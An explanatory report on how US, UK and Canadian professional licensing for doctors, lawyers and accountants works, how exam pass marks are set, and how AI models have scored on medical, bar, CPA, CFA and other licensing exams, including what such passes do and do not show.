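# How licensing boards and professional bodies respond when AI passes their exams

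## Professional licences, the exams behind them and who controls each

A professional licence is permission from a public authority to practise a profession, and the authority can revoke it. In the United States, the states, not the federal government, license doctors, lawyers and certified public accountants (CPAs). Each profession has a standardised exam that nearly every applicant must pass, and AI systems now pass those exams. How much that matters depends partly on the exam's role in licensing and on who can change the exam or the licence. The exam is one of several requirements, and private organisations write most of the questions but cannot license anyone.

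### What a licence requires besides the exam

Medical licences have the most requirements. An applicant for a full licence needs a medical degree and at least one year of postgraduate training, and some states want two or three years, according to *About Physician Licensure*, a guide from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB). During this training, called residency, new doctors treat patients under the supervision of senior colleagues. Most applicants take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts called Steps. Students at US medical schools usually sit the first two before they graduate and the last during residency. The state board then verifies the degree and the training, searches a disciplinary database, and asks about health, malpractice judgments and criminal convictions. It may also interview the applicant. Doctors must renew the licence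 every year or two, and nearly all states require proof of continuing education for renewal.

The licence covers medicine in general, so a cardiologist and a psychiatrist hold the same one. Professional bodies separately certify doctors in specialties. Most US doctors have this certification, largely because hospitals look for it, but they do not need it for a licence.

Lawyers face a shorter list of requirements. Terry (2024), a scholar of lawyer regulation, divides it into an "input", typically a degree from a law school accredited by the American Bar Association (ABA), and an "output", a pass in the bar exam, alongside a check of character and fitness. Most states also require a separate ethics exam, and many require continuing education after admission. The usual list does not include supervised practice, so a new lawyer in most states can take on clients soon after passing. States therefore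 rely more on the bar exam to show that a lawyer is competent than they rely on the USMLE to show that a doctor is. Wisconsin, however, admits graduates of its own law schools without the bar exam, and California lets people study in a law office instead of attending law school.

States have changed the education and experience requirements for accountants but kept the same exam. The CPA exam has four sections, and candidates need a score of 75 on each, according to the *CPA Exam Candidate Guide* (2026) from the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA). Until recently, most states also required 150 credit hours of college, in effect a fifth year, plus a year of work experience. The model rules now offer another route. *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility* (Liger-Burton, 2025) describes it as an ordinary bachelor's degree, two years of experience and the same exam.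 About 42 states had adopted a version of this route by June 2026, mainly to relieve a shortage of accountants, according to CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths* (2025).

The CPA is a licence, despite the word "certified" in its name. In Illinois, a candidate who has passed every section of the CPA exam and finished the coursework can receive a "certification" of that fact. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0228*, this certification is not equivalent to a licence and gives no right to use the CPA title.

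Licence holders also remain subject to discipline. According to NASBA's *Exam Partners*, state accountancy boards write rules of conduct, investigate complaints and punish misconduct. Medical boards and state courts do the same in their fields. A doctor who harms patients through carelessness can lose the licence despite having passed the exam.

### Who writes the exams and who grants the licences

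| | Doctors | Lawyers | CPAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs or writes the exam | National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) and FSMB | National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), for most content in most states | American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) |
| Decides the pass mark | USMLE committee | Each state | AICPA's Board of Examiners |
| Grants and withdraws the licence | State medical boards | State supreme courts | State boards of accountancy |
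| Main national association | American Medical Association (AMA) | ABA | AICPA |

The FSMB represents the state medical boards and, with the NBME, owns the USMLE, which in 1992 replaced a set of competing exams with a single path for holders of the MD degree. The FSMB has no authority over individual doctors. Sherman (2026), an FSMB lawyer giving personal views, wrote in the talk *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, "We don't license or discipline — our member boards do."

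Law differs from the other two professions because judges hold the licensing power. A state's highest court normally controls admission, conduct rules and discipline, Terry explains, even where the legislature has passed statutes on the subject. The NCBE supplies the exam. Before 1972 each state wrote its own questions, often using local lawyers and with little checking for fairness or accuracy, according to Koepke's (2025) history in the NCBE's magazine. By January 2026, 48 jurisdictions (states, territories and the District of Columbia) had announced plans to adopt the NCBE's newest test, the NextGen Uniform Bar Exam. Each still sets its own passing score.

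In accounting, the AICPA writes and scores the exam, a company called Prometric delivers it at test centres, and NASBA passes the results to the 55 boards as "advisory scores", because only a board can act on them. In practice, the boards rely heavily on the exam body. Few have the resources to evaluate the exam themselves, so they depend on a NASBA committee, the CPA Examination Review Board (2025), which inspects the process every year and reported in September 2025 that it had found nothing to prevent boards from relying on the results. A board could legally reject the exam, but it would struggle to build a replacement.

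The AICPA writes the accountants' entrance exam and is also the profession's largest membership body. The AMA and the ABA do not write their professions' entrance exams. The AMA sets policy for its members, lobbies, and co-sponsors the body that accredits MD programmes. Terry describes the ABA as a voluntary association without regulatory authority, but every state's high court has based its conduct rules on the ABA's model rules, and most have relied on the ABA to decide which law schools to recognise.

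State courts give the ABA this second kind of influence, and in 2026 several withdrew it. The Texas supreme court was the first, taking over the approval of law schools in January, though it expected no immediate change to the list of approved schools (Wendel, 2026, *Why All the Controversy Over ABA Accreditation of Law Schools?*). Florida followed with support from the Federal Trade Commission, which argued that practising lawyers have an incentive to limit the number of their competitors. By October, Alabama, Ohio and Tennessee had also dropped the requirement of an ABA-accredited degree, amid Republican criticism of the ABA's diversity standards (Moody, 2026, *Tennessee Drops ABA Accreditation Requirement*). Texas may yet reverse its decision, as its incoming chief justice wants to restore the ABA's role (Hill, November 2026, *Texas' chief justice-elect wants to bring back ABA accreditation*).

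### How a pass mark comes to represent minimum competence

Exam bodies describe the pass mark as minimum competence, the lowest level of knowledge and skill that is safe for entry to the profession. Panels of experienced practitioners set the mark by judgement, since no measurement can determine it. They begin by agreeing on a description of an imaginary candidate who only just deserves to pass.

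The NCBE did this for the NextGen exam in May 2025 with 84 lawyers, judges, law teachers and admissions officials. Schwartz (2025), who directs the NCBE's work on test measurement, reports that the panel imagined someone who knows the core legal concepts, spots the significant issues, can do basic research and writes at a functional level, but might still need guidance with complex analysis and professional judgement. More than two thirds of the panel had held a licence for at least 16 years, so most were describing a much earlier stage of their careers, although over 80 per cent had current or recent experience of working with new lawyers.

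For multiple-choice questions the panel used a version of the Angoff method, named after the psychologist William Angoff. Each judge reads a question and estimates how many of 100 barely competent candidates would answer it correctly. Organisers often put the task this way, Albanese (2017) explains, because experts sometimes find it hard to estimate one person's likelihood of success. The organisers then average the estimates. An invented example with three judges and four questions shows the arithmetic:

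| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Question 2 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 75 |
| Question 3 | 65 | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| Question 4 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Judge's own average | 72.5 | 63.75 | 58.75 | 65 |

The pass mark is 65 per cent, or 130 correct answers on a 200-question exam of similar difficulty. A candidate may miss most of the hard questions and still pass. The pass mark also depends on who the judges are. A panel of people like Judge A would require 145 correct answers, and a panel like Judge C about 118. Large panels reduce that effect, and the NCBE's judges discussed their first estimates and then rated the questions again.

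Essays and practical tasks need a different method, so the NCBE's panel read real answers from a trial exam and picked out those that seemed just good enough, without knowing their marks. On the last day, the panel said what range of passing scores and failure rates it considered reasonable, as a check on the standard the other two methods had produced. According to Schwartz, the three methods gave closely matching results. The final check brings in considerations besides competence, because a view about acceptable failure rates is partly a view about how many new lawyers there should be. Merritt, the *Building a Better Bar* study's main author, asked in the ABA Journal how the NCBE's advisers had weighed protecting clients from poor lawyers against having enough lawyers to meet demand.

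The result was a recommended range of 610 to 620 (NCBE, *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range*, 2025). Each jurisdiction picks its own passing score, so a candidate with 615 could be judged minimally competent in one state but not in a neighbouring one. Medicine avoids this by using one national standard, though that standard changes over time. In June 2025 the USMLE committee raised the pass mark for Step 2 Clinical Knowledge from 214 to 218, effective 1 July, after considering expert panels, surveys, performance trends and score precision (USMLE, *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025*, 2025).

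None of these figures is a percentage. The AICPA's examiners first decide how good a performance must be to pass, then label that point 75 on a scale from 0 to 99. The Journal of Accountancy has explained this to candidates who assumed they needed three quarters of the answers right. Scoring 75 per cent on practice questions therefore does not show that a person or a model would pass.

### Practice acts, reserved acts and protected titles

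A practice act is the statute that defines a profession's work and sets out who may do it. The long title of Pennsylvania's accountancy law, as reproduced in Justia's *2025 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2025), covers exams, education, experience, firm ownership, discipline, the state board's powers, and unlawful acts. Such laws restrict unlicensed people mainly through reserved acts and protected titles. A reserved act is a task that only a licence holder may lawfully perform, such as prescribing a drug or signing an audit opinion. A protected title is a name that only licence holders may use. In most states, a medical graduate without a licence may not present themselves to the public as a physician.

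Only licensed professionals may do most medical work. Washington State's definition of practising medicine covers anyone who offers to "diagnose, cure, advise, or prescribe for any human disease" or other condition, physical or mental, real or imaginary, by any means. *Unlicensed Practice of Medicine*, which Karinen wrote as executive director of the state's medical commission, counts at least 15 exemptions, many of them for other licensed professions such as nursing and dentistry. The range of work reserved for lawyers is similarly broad. Each state has its own definition of the unauthorized practice of law (UPL), which means doing legal work without a licence or other authorisation, and the rules typically cover business transactions and regulatory work as well as court cases.

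Accounting reserves much less work for licensees. In Arkansas only licensees may offer attest services, which involve examining financial statements and reporting on whether others can rely on them. The same statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, lets anyone prepare tax returns or give management advice. Utah bars unlicensed people from issuing reports on someone else's financial statements, according to FindLaw's *Utah Code Title 58. Occupations and Professions § 58-26a-501. Unlawful conduct*. Titles are more strongly protected. Pennsylvania restricts "certified public accountant" and other titles that people might confuse with it. Alabama takes a broader view of public accountancy for CPAs with inactive licences, counting bookkeeping and tax preparation among the work they may not do, according to the Alabama State Board of Public Accountancy's *Alabama Newsletter August 2025* (2025).

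One office may discipline licensees while another enforces the practice act against people without a licence. Washington's medical commission disciplines doctors, but the state's Secretary of Health pursues people who practise without a licence. Karinen links this arrangement to antitrust law, which can create legal problems for a board of practitioners that drives out unlicensed competitors. When FIFA asked whether visiting football clubs' doctors would need Washington licences for the 2025 Club World Cup, the commission pointed to the exemptions and referred the organisers to the Department of Health.

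### The United Kingdom and Canada

British law reserves less work for licensed professionals than American law. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved activities, including conducting litigation, appearing in court and preparing certain property and probate documents. Ordinary legal advice is not on the list, so anyone may sell it, but only solicitors may use the title "solicitor". Terry describes US rules as stricter than those of countries that reserve only litigation or a few kinds of transaction. The General Medical Council registers doctors and issues their licences, but Britain has no general offence of practising medicine without one. Pretending to be a registered doctor is an offence, and only registered professionals may perform particular acts, such as prescribing prescription-only medicines. Anyone may trade as an accountant, but only registered auditors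 may sign a company's statutory audit.

Canada's provinces license professionals, much as US states do. Ontario's Regulated Health Professions Act, 1991 lists "controlled acts", including communicating a diagnosis and prescribing a drug, and separate statutes assign those acts to particular professions. Ontario's rules on legal work are closer to those in the US than in England, since applying legal principles to a client's circumstances generally requires a licence. The Law Society of Ontario, whose governing board consists mostly of elected lawyers, sets the licensing exams, grants the licences and disciplines licensees. It can therefore change the exam and the other conditions of entry together, whereas the NCBE must persuade dozens of separate courts.

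## What AI systems scored on medical, bar, accounting and finance exams

Exam bodies keep their live questions secret, so researchers usually test AI systems on retired questions, official practice papers or commercial mock exams. They also choose how to present the questions, which ones to leave out and who marks the essays. In early 2023 those choices could decide whether a model passed. The best models now score so far above most pass marks that the choices rarely affect whether they pass, but the choices still affect marks for written answers and claims of a perfect score.

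### Medicine

*Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT within weeks of its release. The researchers took 376 sample questions from the USMLE website, removed those with images or graphs, and gave ChatGPT the remaining 350 or so. Two physicians marked the answers independently, and a third settled their disagreements. On the questions in their original multiple-choice format, ChatGPT scored 55.8 per cent on Step 1, 59.1 on Step 2 and 61.3 on Step 3. The pass mark varies from year to year but is about 60 per cent.

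Those scores exclude responses the physicians classed as "indeterminate", meaning neither right nor wrong. If these count as wrong, the scores drop to 36.1, 56.9 and 55.7, and ChatGPT fails every Step. The abstract's phrase "at or near the passing threshold" is accurate for Step 1 only if the indeterminate responses are excluded.

GPT-4 passed easily a month later. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reports its results on official practice material bought from the NBME. The model answered about 87 per cent of questions correctly on both a 2,173-question self-assessment and the 376-question sample exam. The prompt included five other questions with their answers, and without them GPT-4 scored about 84 per cent. The researchers worked for Microsoft and for OpenAI, which made GPT-4, so OpenAI was partly testing its own product.

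This version of GPT-4 could not see images, but the researchers kept the questions that included them. These questions made up about one in seven on the self-assessment, and GPT-4 answered 70 per cent of them correctly from the text alone. One question refers to a photograph of a patient's oesophagus, but the text also describes ten years of heartburn after late or spicy meals, which points to reflux. If the researchers had marked every image question wrong, GPT-4 would still have scored about 77 per cent.

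Medical scores have since reached the top of the scale. OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search tool for doctors, reported a score above 90 per cent in 2023. In August 2025 OpenEvidence (2025) announced that a new system had scored "a perfect 100%" on the USMLE. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97 per cent in OpenEvidence's own test, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*. Sherman cited the perfect score to regulators in August 2026, but described it more cautiously as a result on "USMLE-style question sets". OpenEvidence published an explanation of every answer, so the questions were almost certainly not secure exam questions.

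Another company, Dendritic Health, reports that its Neural Consult system scored 100 per cent on 325 questions. A system that gets an average of one question in 300 wrong would have about a one-in-three chance of answering all 325 correctly, so a perfect score on a set that small does not show that a system never makes mistakes.

### Law

Half the marks on the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), the predecessor of the NextGen exam, come from writing. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, by Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, tested an early version of GPT-4 on all three parts. The multiple-choice part was an official 200-question practice exam drawn from past sittings. GPT-4 got 75.7 per cent right, compared with 68 per cent for the average student and 49 per cent for ChatGPT. It did best on contracts and worst on civil procedure, which was also the students' weakest subject.

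The written part consisted of six essay questions and two practical tasks from the July 2022 exam. The practical tasks ask for a document such as a memo, which candidates must base on the legal materials supplied, ignoring what they know of real law. The researchers gave GPT-4 one sub-question at a time and lightly reworded the essay questions. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded its answers by comparing them with good answers from real candidates, and gave it an average of 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the practical tasks. Its mistakes included miscalculating a division of trust assets and misapplying the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property rule that many law students also find very hard.

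GPT-4 scored 297 out of 400, with 157 points for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the practical tasks. State pass marks ranged from 260 to 273.

The written marks are the least certain part of that total. The two authors who gave them knew they were marking an AI's work, and they did not report using an official marking scheme or having trained as bar exam graders. Other lawyers who saw samples without knowing the source gave the same marks or higher. To reach 273, the passing score in the strictest state, GPT-4 needed 116 of the 200 points for writing, an average of about 3.5 out of 6 on the researchers' conversion. It would have failed there only if stricter graders had taken away more than a sixth of its written points.

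In 2023 researchers at the legal technology company LegalOn Technologies tested four models on 500 questions that a law professor had written in the style of the separate legal ethics exam. GPT-4 answered 74 per cent correctly and Anthropic's Claude 2 67 per cent, LawNext reported. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 scored below 50 per cent. The researchers estimated that the pass mark was between 56 and 64 per cent, depending on the state. Because the questions were new, they are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data, but it is harder to know whether they were as difficult as those in the real exam.

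### The dispute over the "90th percentile"

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". News outlets and legal scholars repeated the claim. The National Conference of Bar Examiners does not publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam, so they have to be estimated from other data. OpenAI gave no source for its figure, but the figure is consistent with a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

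February is an unusual sitting. Most of the people who take the exam then failed it in July, and repeat candidates score much lower than first-time ones. GPT-4's rank falls when the comparison group changes, although its score stays the same:

| GPT-4 compared with | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, written half |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 69th |
| July candidates | about 68th | about 48th |
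| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | about 15th |

The first two rows come from Illinois data, and the other two are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. First-time candidates average about 288, so GPT-4 scored only about ten points above that average.

The last row follows from the one above it. Out of 100 first-time candidates, about 62 score lower than GPT-4. Roughly 30 of those 62 also score below 270, the most common pass mark, and so do not become lawyers. Excluding those 30 leaves 70 candidates, and GPT-4 scores higher than 32 of them, or a little under half. On the written half of the exam, it scores lower than about 85 per cent of the people who passed.

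GPT-4 still passed. Each UBE state sets a fixed passing score, and GPT-4's 297 was at least 24 points above every one of them. Percentiles are much more sensitive to small errors. With nine fewer points for writing, GPT-4 would have dropped from about the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th on that half of the exam, but its total of 288 would still have passed in every UBE state. OpenAI was therefore right that GPT-4 had passed, though its claim was misleading about how GPT-4 compared with lawyers.

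### Accounting and finance

Before their bar exam study, some members of Katz's team devised a way to assess models on the CPA exam's simulations, which are open-ended practical tasks. A percentage on these tasks would not by itself show a pass, because candidates need a scaled score of 75.

In finance, researchers have compared older and newer models on the same questions. The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification is a certification for investment professionals, with exams at three levels. Level I consists of separate multiple-choice questions, Level II attaches them to case studies, and Level III adds written answers. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, ran older and newer models on the same 980 mock questions. These are the percentages for five of the models when the researchers told them to reason step by step:

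| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4 | 48.3 | 52.3 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4 | 80.9 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 73.9 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5 | 96.7 | 92.6 | 75.0 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0 | 92.0 | 80.3 | 92.0 |

The researchers required 70 per cent overall at Level I, 60 at Level II and an average of 63 across the two parts of Level III, with minimum scores for each topic at the first two levels. These thresholds are estimates because the CFA Institute does not disclose the percentage that candidates need (*Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning*, 2025), and it may vary slightly between sets of questions. An error of a few points would not change GPT-5's result at the first two levels. At Level III it averaged about 73, roughly ten points above the threshold. Professional ethics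 was the weakest topic for the best models, with error rates of about 17 to 21 per cent at Level II.

An AI model, OpenAI's o4-mini, marked the written answers in that study, and such graders may favour longer answers. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) had tested 23 models on a mock Level III exam, using both an AI grader and a certified CFA grader, who marked all 989 written answers. The best model, o4-mini, scored 79.1 per cent overall. The human grader gave an average of 5.6 points more than the AI grader, so lenient AI marking does not explain that pass.

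### Two exams on which models did worse

AI graders are not always stricter than human graders. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. Candidates must already have passed a legal professional exam and have five years' experience. Few tests of AI have come so close to the conditions human candidates face, since the researchers did not see the questions in advance, kept to the candidates' time limits and submitted one set of answers per model.

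GPT-4.1 scored 74 per cent on the multiple-choice paper. The written paper required a full judgment in a case and was marked by the official jury, with a pass mark of 50 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and Bielik, a small Polish model, 8. All three got zero for their use of legal provisions because they applied real provisions to the wrong points and cited some that did not exist, although the jury found that the judgments looked convincing at first. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis and had it grade the same judgments, and it gave them between 85 and 90.

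The type of answer probably explains much of the difference from the CFA result. A grader can check a short finance answer point by point against a model answer, whereas a judgment has to be a coherent argument. The three AI models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but the result is still a reason to distrust any score for long legal writing that comes only from an AI grader.

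The second exam is part of the process by which a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses nuclear reactor operators. Until 2021 candidates sat a 50-question paper on engineering fundamentals and needed 80 per cent to pass, with no rounding up. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, used 14 of these papers to test Gemma 4 31B, a freely available model that runs on a single workstation. It answered 52 per cent of the questions correctly and passed none of the papers. The researchers then trained it on 3,577 other NRC questions, with explanations written by a stronger model, and let it search official handbooks. After these changes it averaged just under 80 per cent and passed eight papers, about what one would expect from a candidate whose true level is right at the pass mark and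 who would therefore pass roughly half the time.

Hwang and colleagues chose a small model because nuclear plants often cannot send their data to an outside company. They also point out that there is much less training text about running reactors than about medicine or law. The best version of the model scored 68 per cent on the questions that depended on a diagram, about a fifth of the total, and 83 per cent on the rest.

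In one respect the test was harder for the model than for people. The NRC took 40 of every 50 questions directly from a public question bank that candidates could study, but the researchers trained the model without any question that matched one on the test papers. The result shows what a plant could achieve with a model on its own computers, but gives little indication of how the largest models would do.

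### Which weaknesses in the tests still matter

Missing images now matter least, because the leading models can read images, but they remain a problem for models that cannot. In early 2025, a DeepSeek model scored 72 per cent overall on a set of 119 USMLE-style questions and got every image question wrong, while xAI's Grok scored 92 per cent.

The possibility that a model trained on the exam questions is harder to rule out. A model that has seen a question and its answer may repeat the answer without being able to solve a similar problem. Kung and colleagues used questions that became public after ChatGPT's training data ended, and searched Google to check that a sample of them had not appeared earlier. This precaution soon stops working, because later models can train on the same questions and on websites that discuss the answers. Shetty and colleagues used mock exams behind a paywall.

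The Polish exam allows a rough comparison between old questions and unseen ones. Without any reference material, GPT-4.1 scored 77.9 per cent on past papers and 72 per cent on the new one. That gap amounts to three questions on a 50-question paper, and could be due to harder questions as easily as memorisation. With the researchers' most complex search system, the score fell more, from 88.4 to 74 per cent. The researchers had tuned that system on the past papers, which can raise scores on those papers even when the model has memorised nothing.

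Leaked questions would overturn the medical passes only if they accounted for a large share of the correct answers. A model that scored 97 per cent would fall below 60 only if more than a third of its correct answers came from memory alone. Much less leakage would undermine a claim that a system scoring 100 per cent is better than one scoring 97, because the difference on a 325-question set is about ten questions.

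Using practice papers instead of live exams raises a similar issue, but it matters little when a model scores 95 per cent on multiple-choice questions, unless the live questions are far harder than the official practice ones. It matters more for written papers, where the margins are smaller and marks depend on the grader. Exam bodies could settle most of this by giving current models secure questions and having trained graders mark the essays without knowing who or what wrote them.

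## What a pass shows about a person and what it shows about a model

Exam bodies have had to explain why a test that a chatbot can pass is still worth setting. Some disputed that AI had passed. Several also argued that a pass was never meant to certify competence by itself, since people must meet other requirements too. That argument is largely right about models. A board trusts a person's score partly because of what it knows about human candidates, and much of that is untrue of a model. But the argument also raises doubts about the exams, because the evidence that they predict good practice in humans is modest in medicine and weak in law.

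### How the exam bodies replied

The owners of the medical licensing exam were among the first to respond. In February 2023, they said it was "not surprising" that ChatGPT had answered practice questions correctly, because the questions largely reflected medical knowledge available online (USMLE, 2023). The practice questions also left out parts of the real exam, including heart sounds and computer simulations of clinical skills. They therefore saw too little evidence that AI could pass the real exam, though they thought models might soon improve dramatically.

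The AICPA raised similar objections after two researchers reported that GPT-4 and some rival models had passed multiple-choice sections of a commercial practice exam for accountants. A spokesperson disputed the word "passed", according to Financial Planning's *Which generative AI model did best on the CPA exam?* The spokesperson said the researchers had used retired questions, had left out the half of the exam that is not multiple choice, and had probably scored the models by the percentage of correct answers, which is not how the AICPA scores candidates.

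Such objections were reasonable in 2023 but are weaker now that the best models score above 90 per cent on medical questions and can read images.

The NCBE did not dispute GPT-4's result on the bar exam. *An NCBE Anniversary, NextGen Bar Exam Developments, and Thoughts on ChatGPT-4*, by its president, Gundersen (2023), called the result "not that surprising" and mentioned only in a footnote that the researchers had used released questions. Gundersen described a colleague who asked GPT-4 a legal research question and got the right answer, supported by a case that nobody could find. She added that lawyers have empathy, judgement and insight, which she did not expect AI to replace soon. But the bar exam does not measure empathy or the ability to win a client's trust, so her argument supports the value of lawyers more than the value of the exam.

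Oranje (2023), the NCBE's head of assessment, was "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 had not got a perfect score. He described AI as a way of combining a great deal of expertise, and asked why a system with access to all the legal expertise in the world should get any bar question wrong. He attributed the errors to models like ChatGPT also learning from non-experts and repeating their mistakes. If Oranje is right, a perfect score would mainly show that a model had good sources. A human candidate has to learn and remember the law, and examiners have always treated that as evidence of more than knowledge of the law.

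The fullest defence came from outside the three largest professions, in *AI, ChatGPT, and Licensing Exams* by Mueller, writing as director of assessment at the Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy. He doubted that GPT-4 could pass a secure exam, but argued that a pass would not make the exam less useful for testing people, because boards still need to find out whether they have the minimum knowledge and skill. Candidates must usually also complete a degree and supervised practice and show good character. Mueller added that models mostly reproduced likely answers and had rarely extended their reasoning to new tasks, which was a fair doubt in 2023 but no longer holds.

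The CFA Institute responded similarly when models passed all three levels of its exam. The institute's *AI Can Pass the CFA® Exam, But It Cannot Replace Analysts* (2025) describes a well-defined body of knowledge as "precisely where AI is expected to excel". A comment on the institute's website, attributed to its head of education, Wiese (2025), described the models' success as limited to "structured exam environments". The charter also requires 4,000 hours of relevant work, at least two references and a yearly commitment to a code of ethics (CFA Institute, 2025).

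The strength of this defence depends on the other requirements. It is stronger for doctors and accountants than for new lawyers, who in most states need no supervised practice. The AICPA's claim for its own exam is suitably narrow. AICPA & CIMA's *Trust in the CPA Exam* (2025) says the exam helps to assure boards that candidates have "enough technical knowledge and skill for initial licensure".

### From an answer to a licence

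Michael Kane, a measurement specialist who once directed research at the NCBE, devised a way to set out what must be true before anyone can act on a test score. He breaks the reasoning into four inferences, which testing specialists together call a validity argument. According to *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the subject, an answer leads to a score, and the score to a conclusion about how the candidate would do on everything the test might have asked. That conclusion supports a prediction about performance in real life, and the prediction supports a decision, such as granting a licence. Any of these inferences can fail while the others hold.

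The evidence for the chain also applies only to the people it was collected from. Validity evidence does not "travel" with a test to a new population or purpose, according to *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions*. Evidence that an exam works for medical students finishing a paediatrics placement would not justify using it to license paediatric residents, and a language model differs from those students much more than a resident does.

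An exam question might, for example, describe a 24-year-old with type 1 diabetes who has skipped several doses of insulin and now has vomiting, thirst, abdominal pain and deep, rapid breathing, and ask for the most likely diagnosis. The answer is diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) includes a script for a patient with much the same problem, who opens a chat with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". The diabetes, the skipped insulin and the strange breathing come up only later, along with a plan to go to sleep.

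When a candidate picks the correct answer, the exam body assumes that the mark reflects the candidate's own judgement. Identity checks and supervised test centres make that reasonable for people. When a model answers, the researchers choose the format, and the format can change the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same asthma emergency, 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered in its own words, but only 4 times when it had to reply with a letter from A to D. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. A model's letter can therefore differ from the advice it would give a patient. This cannot matter much on most licensing questions, since the leading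 models score so highly with letters.

No exam can cover all of medicine, so the board assumes that someone who does well on a few hundred questions would do about as well on the thousands left out. *It does not have to be either or!* explains that this assumption holds only if the test has many questions that represent the field well. The assumption is fairly safe for the best models, and researchers can check it more thoroughly than they could with a person, because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. It fails if the model has memorised the questions. It also does not apply to kinds of question that nobody has tried on models, which was the USMLE's point about heart sounds and simulations.

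People and models differ most in moving from the exam to practice. An exam question mentions the diabetes and the missed insulin because they matter, and it guarantees that one of the options is right. A doctor who meets the patient with "food poisning" has to discover the diabetes by asking. Taking a history is a large part of diagnosis. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients by Hampton and colleagues. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history agreed with the final one.

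The written question does not test whether a human candidate can take a history either, but a board can assume some ability because nearly every candidate has spent time with patients at medical school and will spend more in residency. A doctor in the room can also hear the patient's breathing. A board cannot infer any of this from a model's score. A model's pass also gives no evidence of perseverance. Castonguay, an accounting professor, argues in Bloomberg Government's *CFA, CPA Exams Prove Valuable Skills* (2025) that employers value a pass partly because it takes hundreds of hours of study and so demonstrates perseverance.

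The bar exam involves the same leap. Bloomberg Tax's *ChatGPT Almost Passed the Bar But Competent Lawyers Do Much More* contrasts exam candidates, who take the facts from a hypothetical, with lawyers, who have to find them. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) goes further, concluding that tests designed for humans "lack construct validity when applied to bots", meaning that they no longer measure what they are supposed to.

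A pass is decent evidence that a model has the knowledge the exam covers. When a doctor has examined a patient and types in a full summary, the model gets something close to an exam question, and its score is a reasonable guide to how well it will respond. The score is a much poorer guide when a patient writes to the model directly.

The panels that set pass marks picture a barely competent human, and they can assume that person has the abilities any graduate has. A model that scores 97 per cent may know far more than that candidate and still be worse at noticing that a patient has left something out. Licensing boards also assume that whoever passed is the one who will practise. Hua and colleagues could not say exactly which OpenAI model they had tested, because the company's label "chat-latest" refers to whichever version is current. A board that relied on a model's score would have to decide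 whether the score still counted after an update.

### What happens when patients describe their own symptoms

The best evidence that exam knowledge does not guarantee good performance in practice is a randomised study led by researchers at Oxford. Bean and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 members of the public to work through medical scenarios, decide what was wrong and choose what to do next. Some used one of three chatbots, based on models from 2024, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified the correct condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, as Hua and colleagues report, and did no better than the control group. Some participants left out important details, and others did not act on a correct suggestion.

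A licensing exam would not have revealed this problem, because the models did very well when they had all the facts. But the participants were acting, and the models are now old. Studies from 2026 have tested newer models, mostly with scripts instead of people, and their results are mixed.

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues ran four scripted cases on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 combinations, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, all three suggested home care suitable for food poisoning or dehydration. None asked about long-term illness or regular medicines, and one asked no questions at all. The models did better when the opening message sounded alarming. When the patient wrote "chest hurt," all three listed danger signs and asked some questions.

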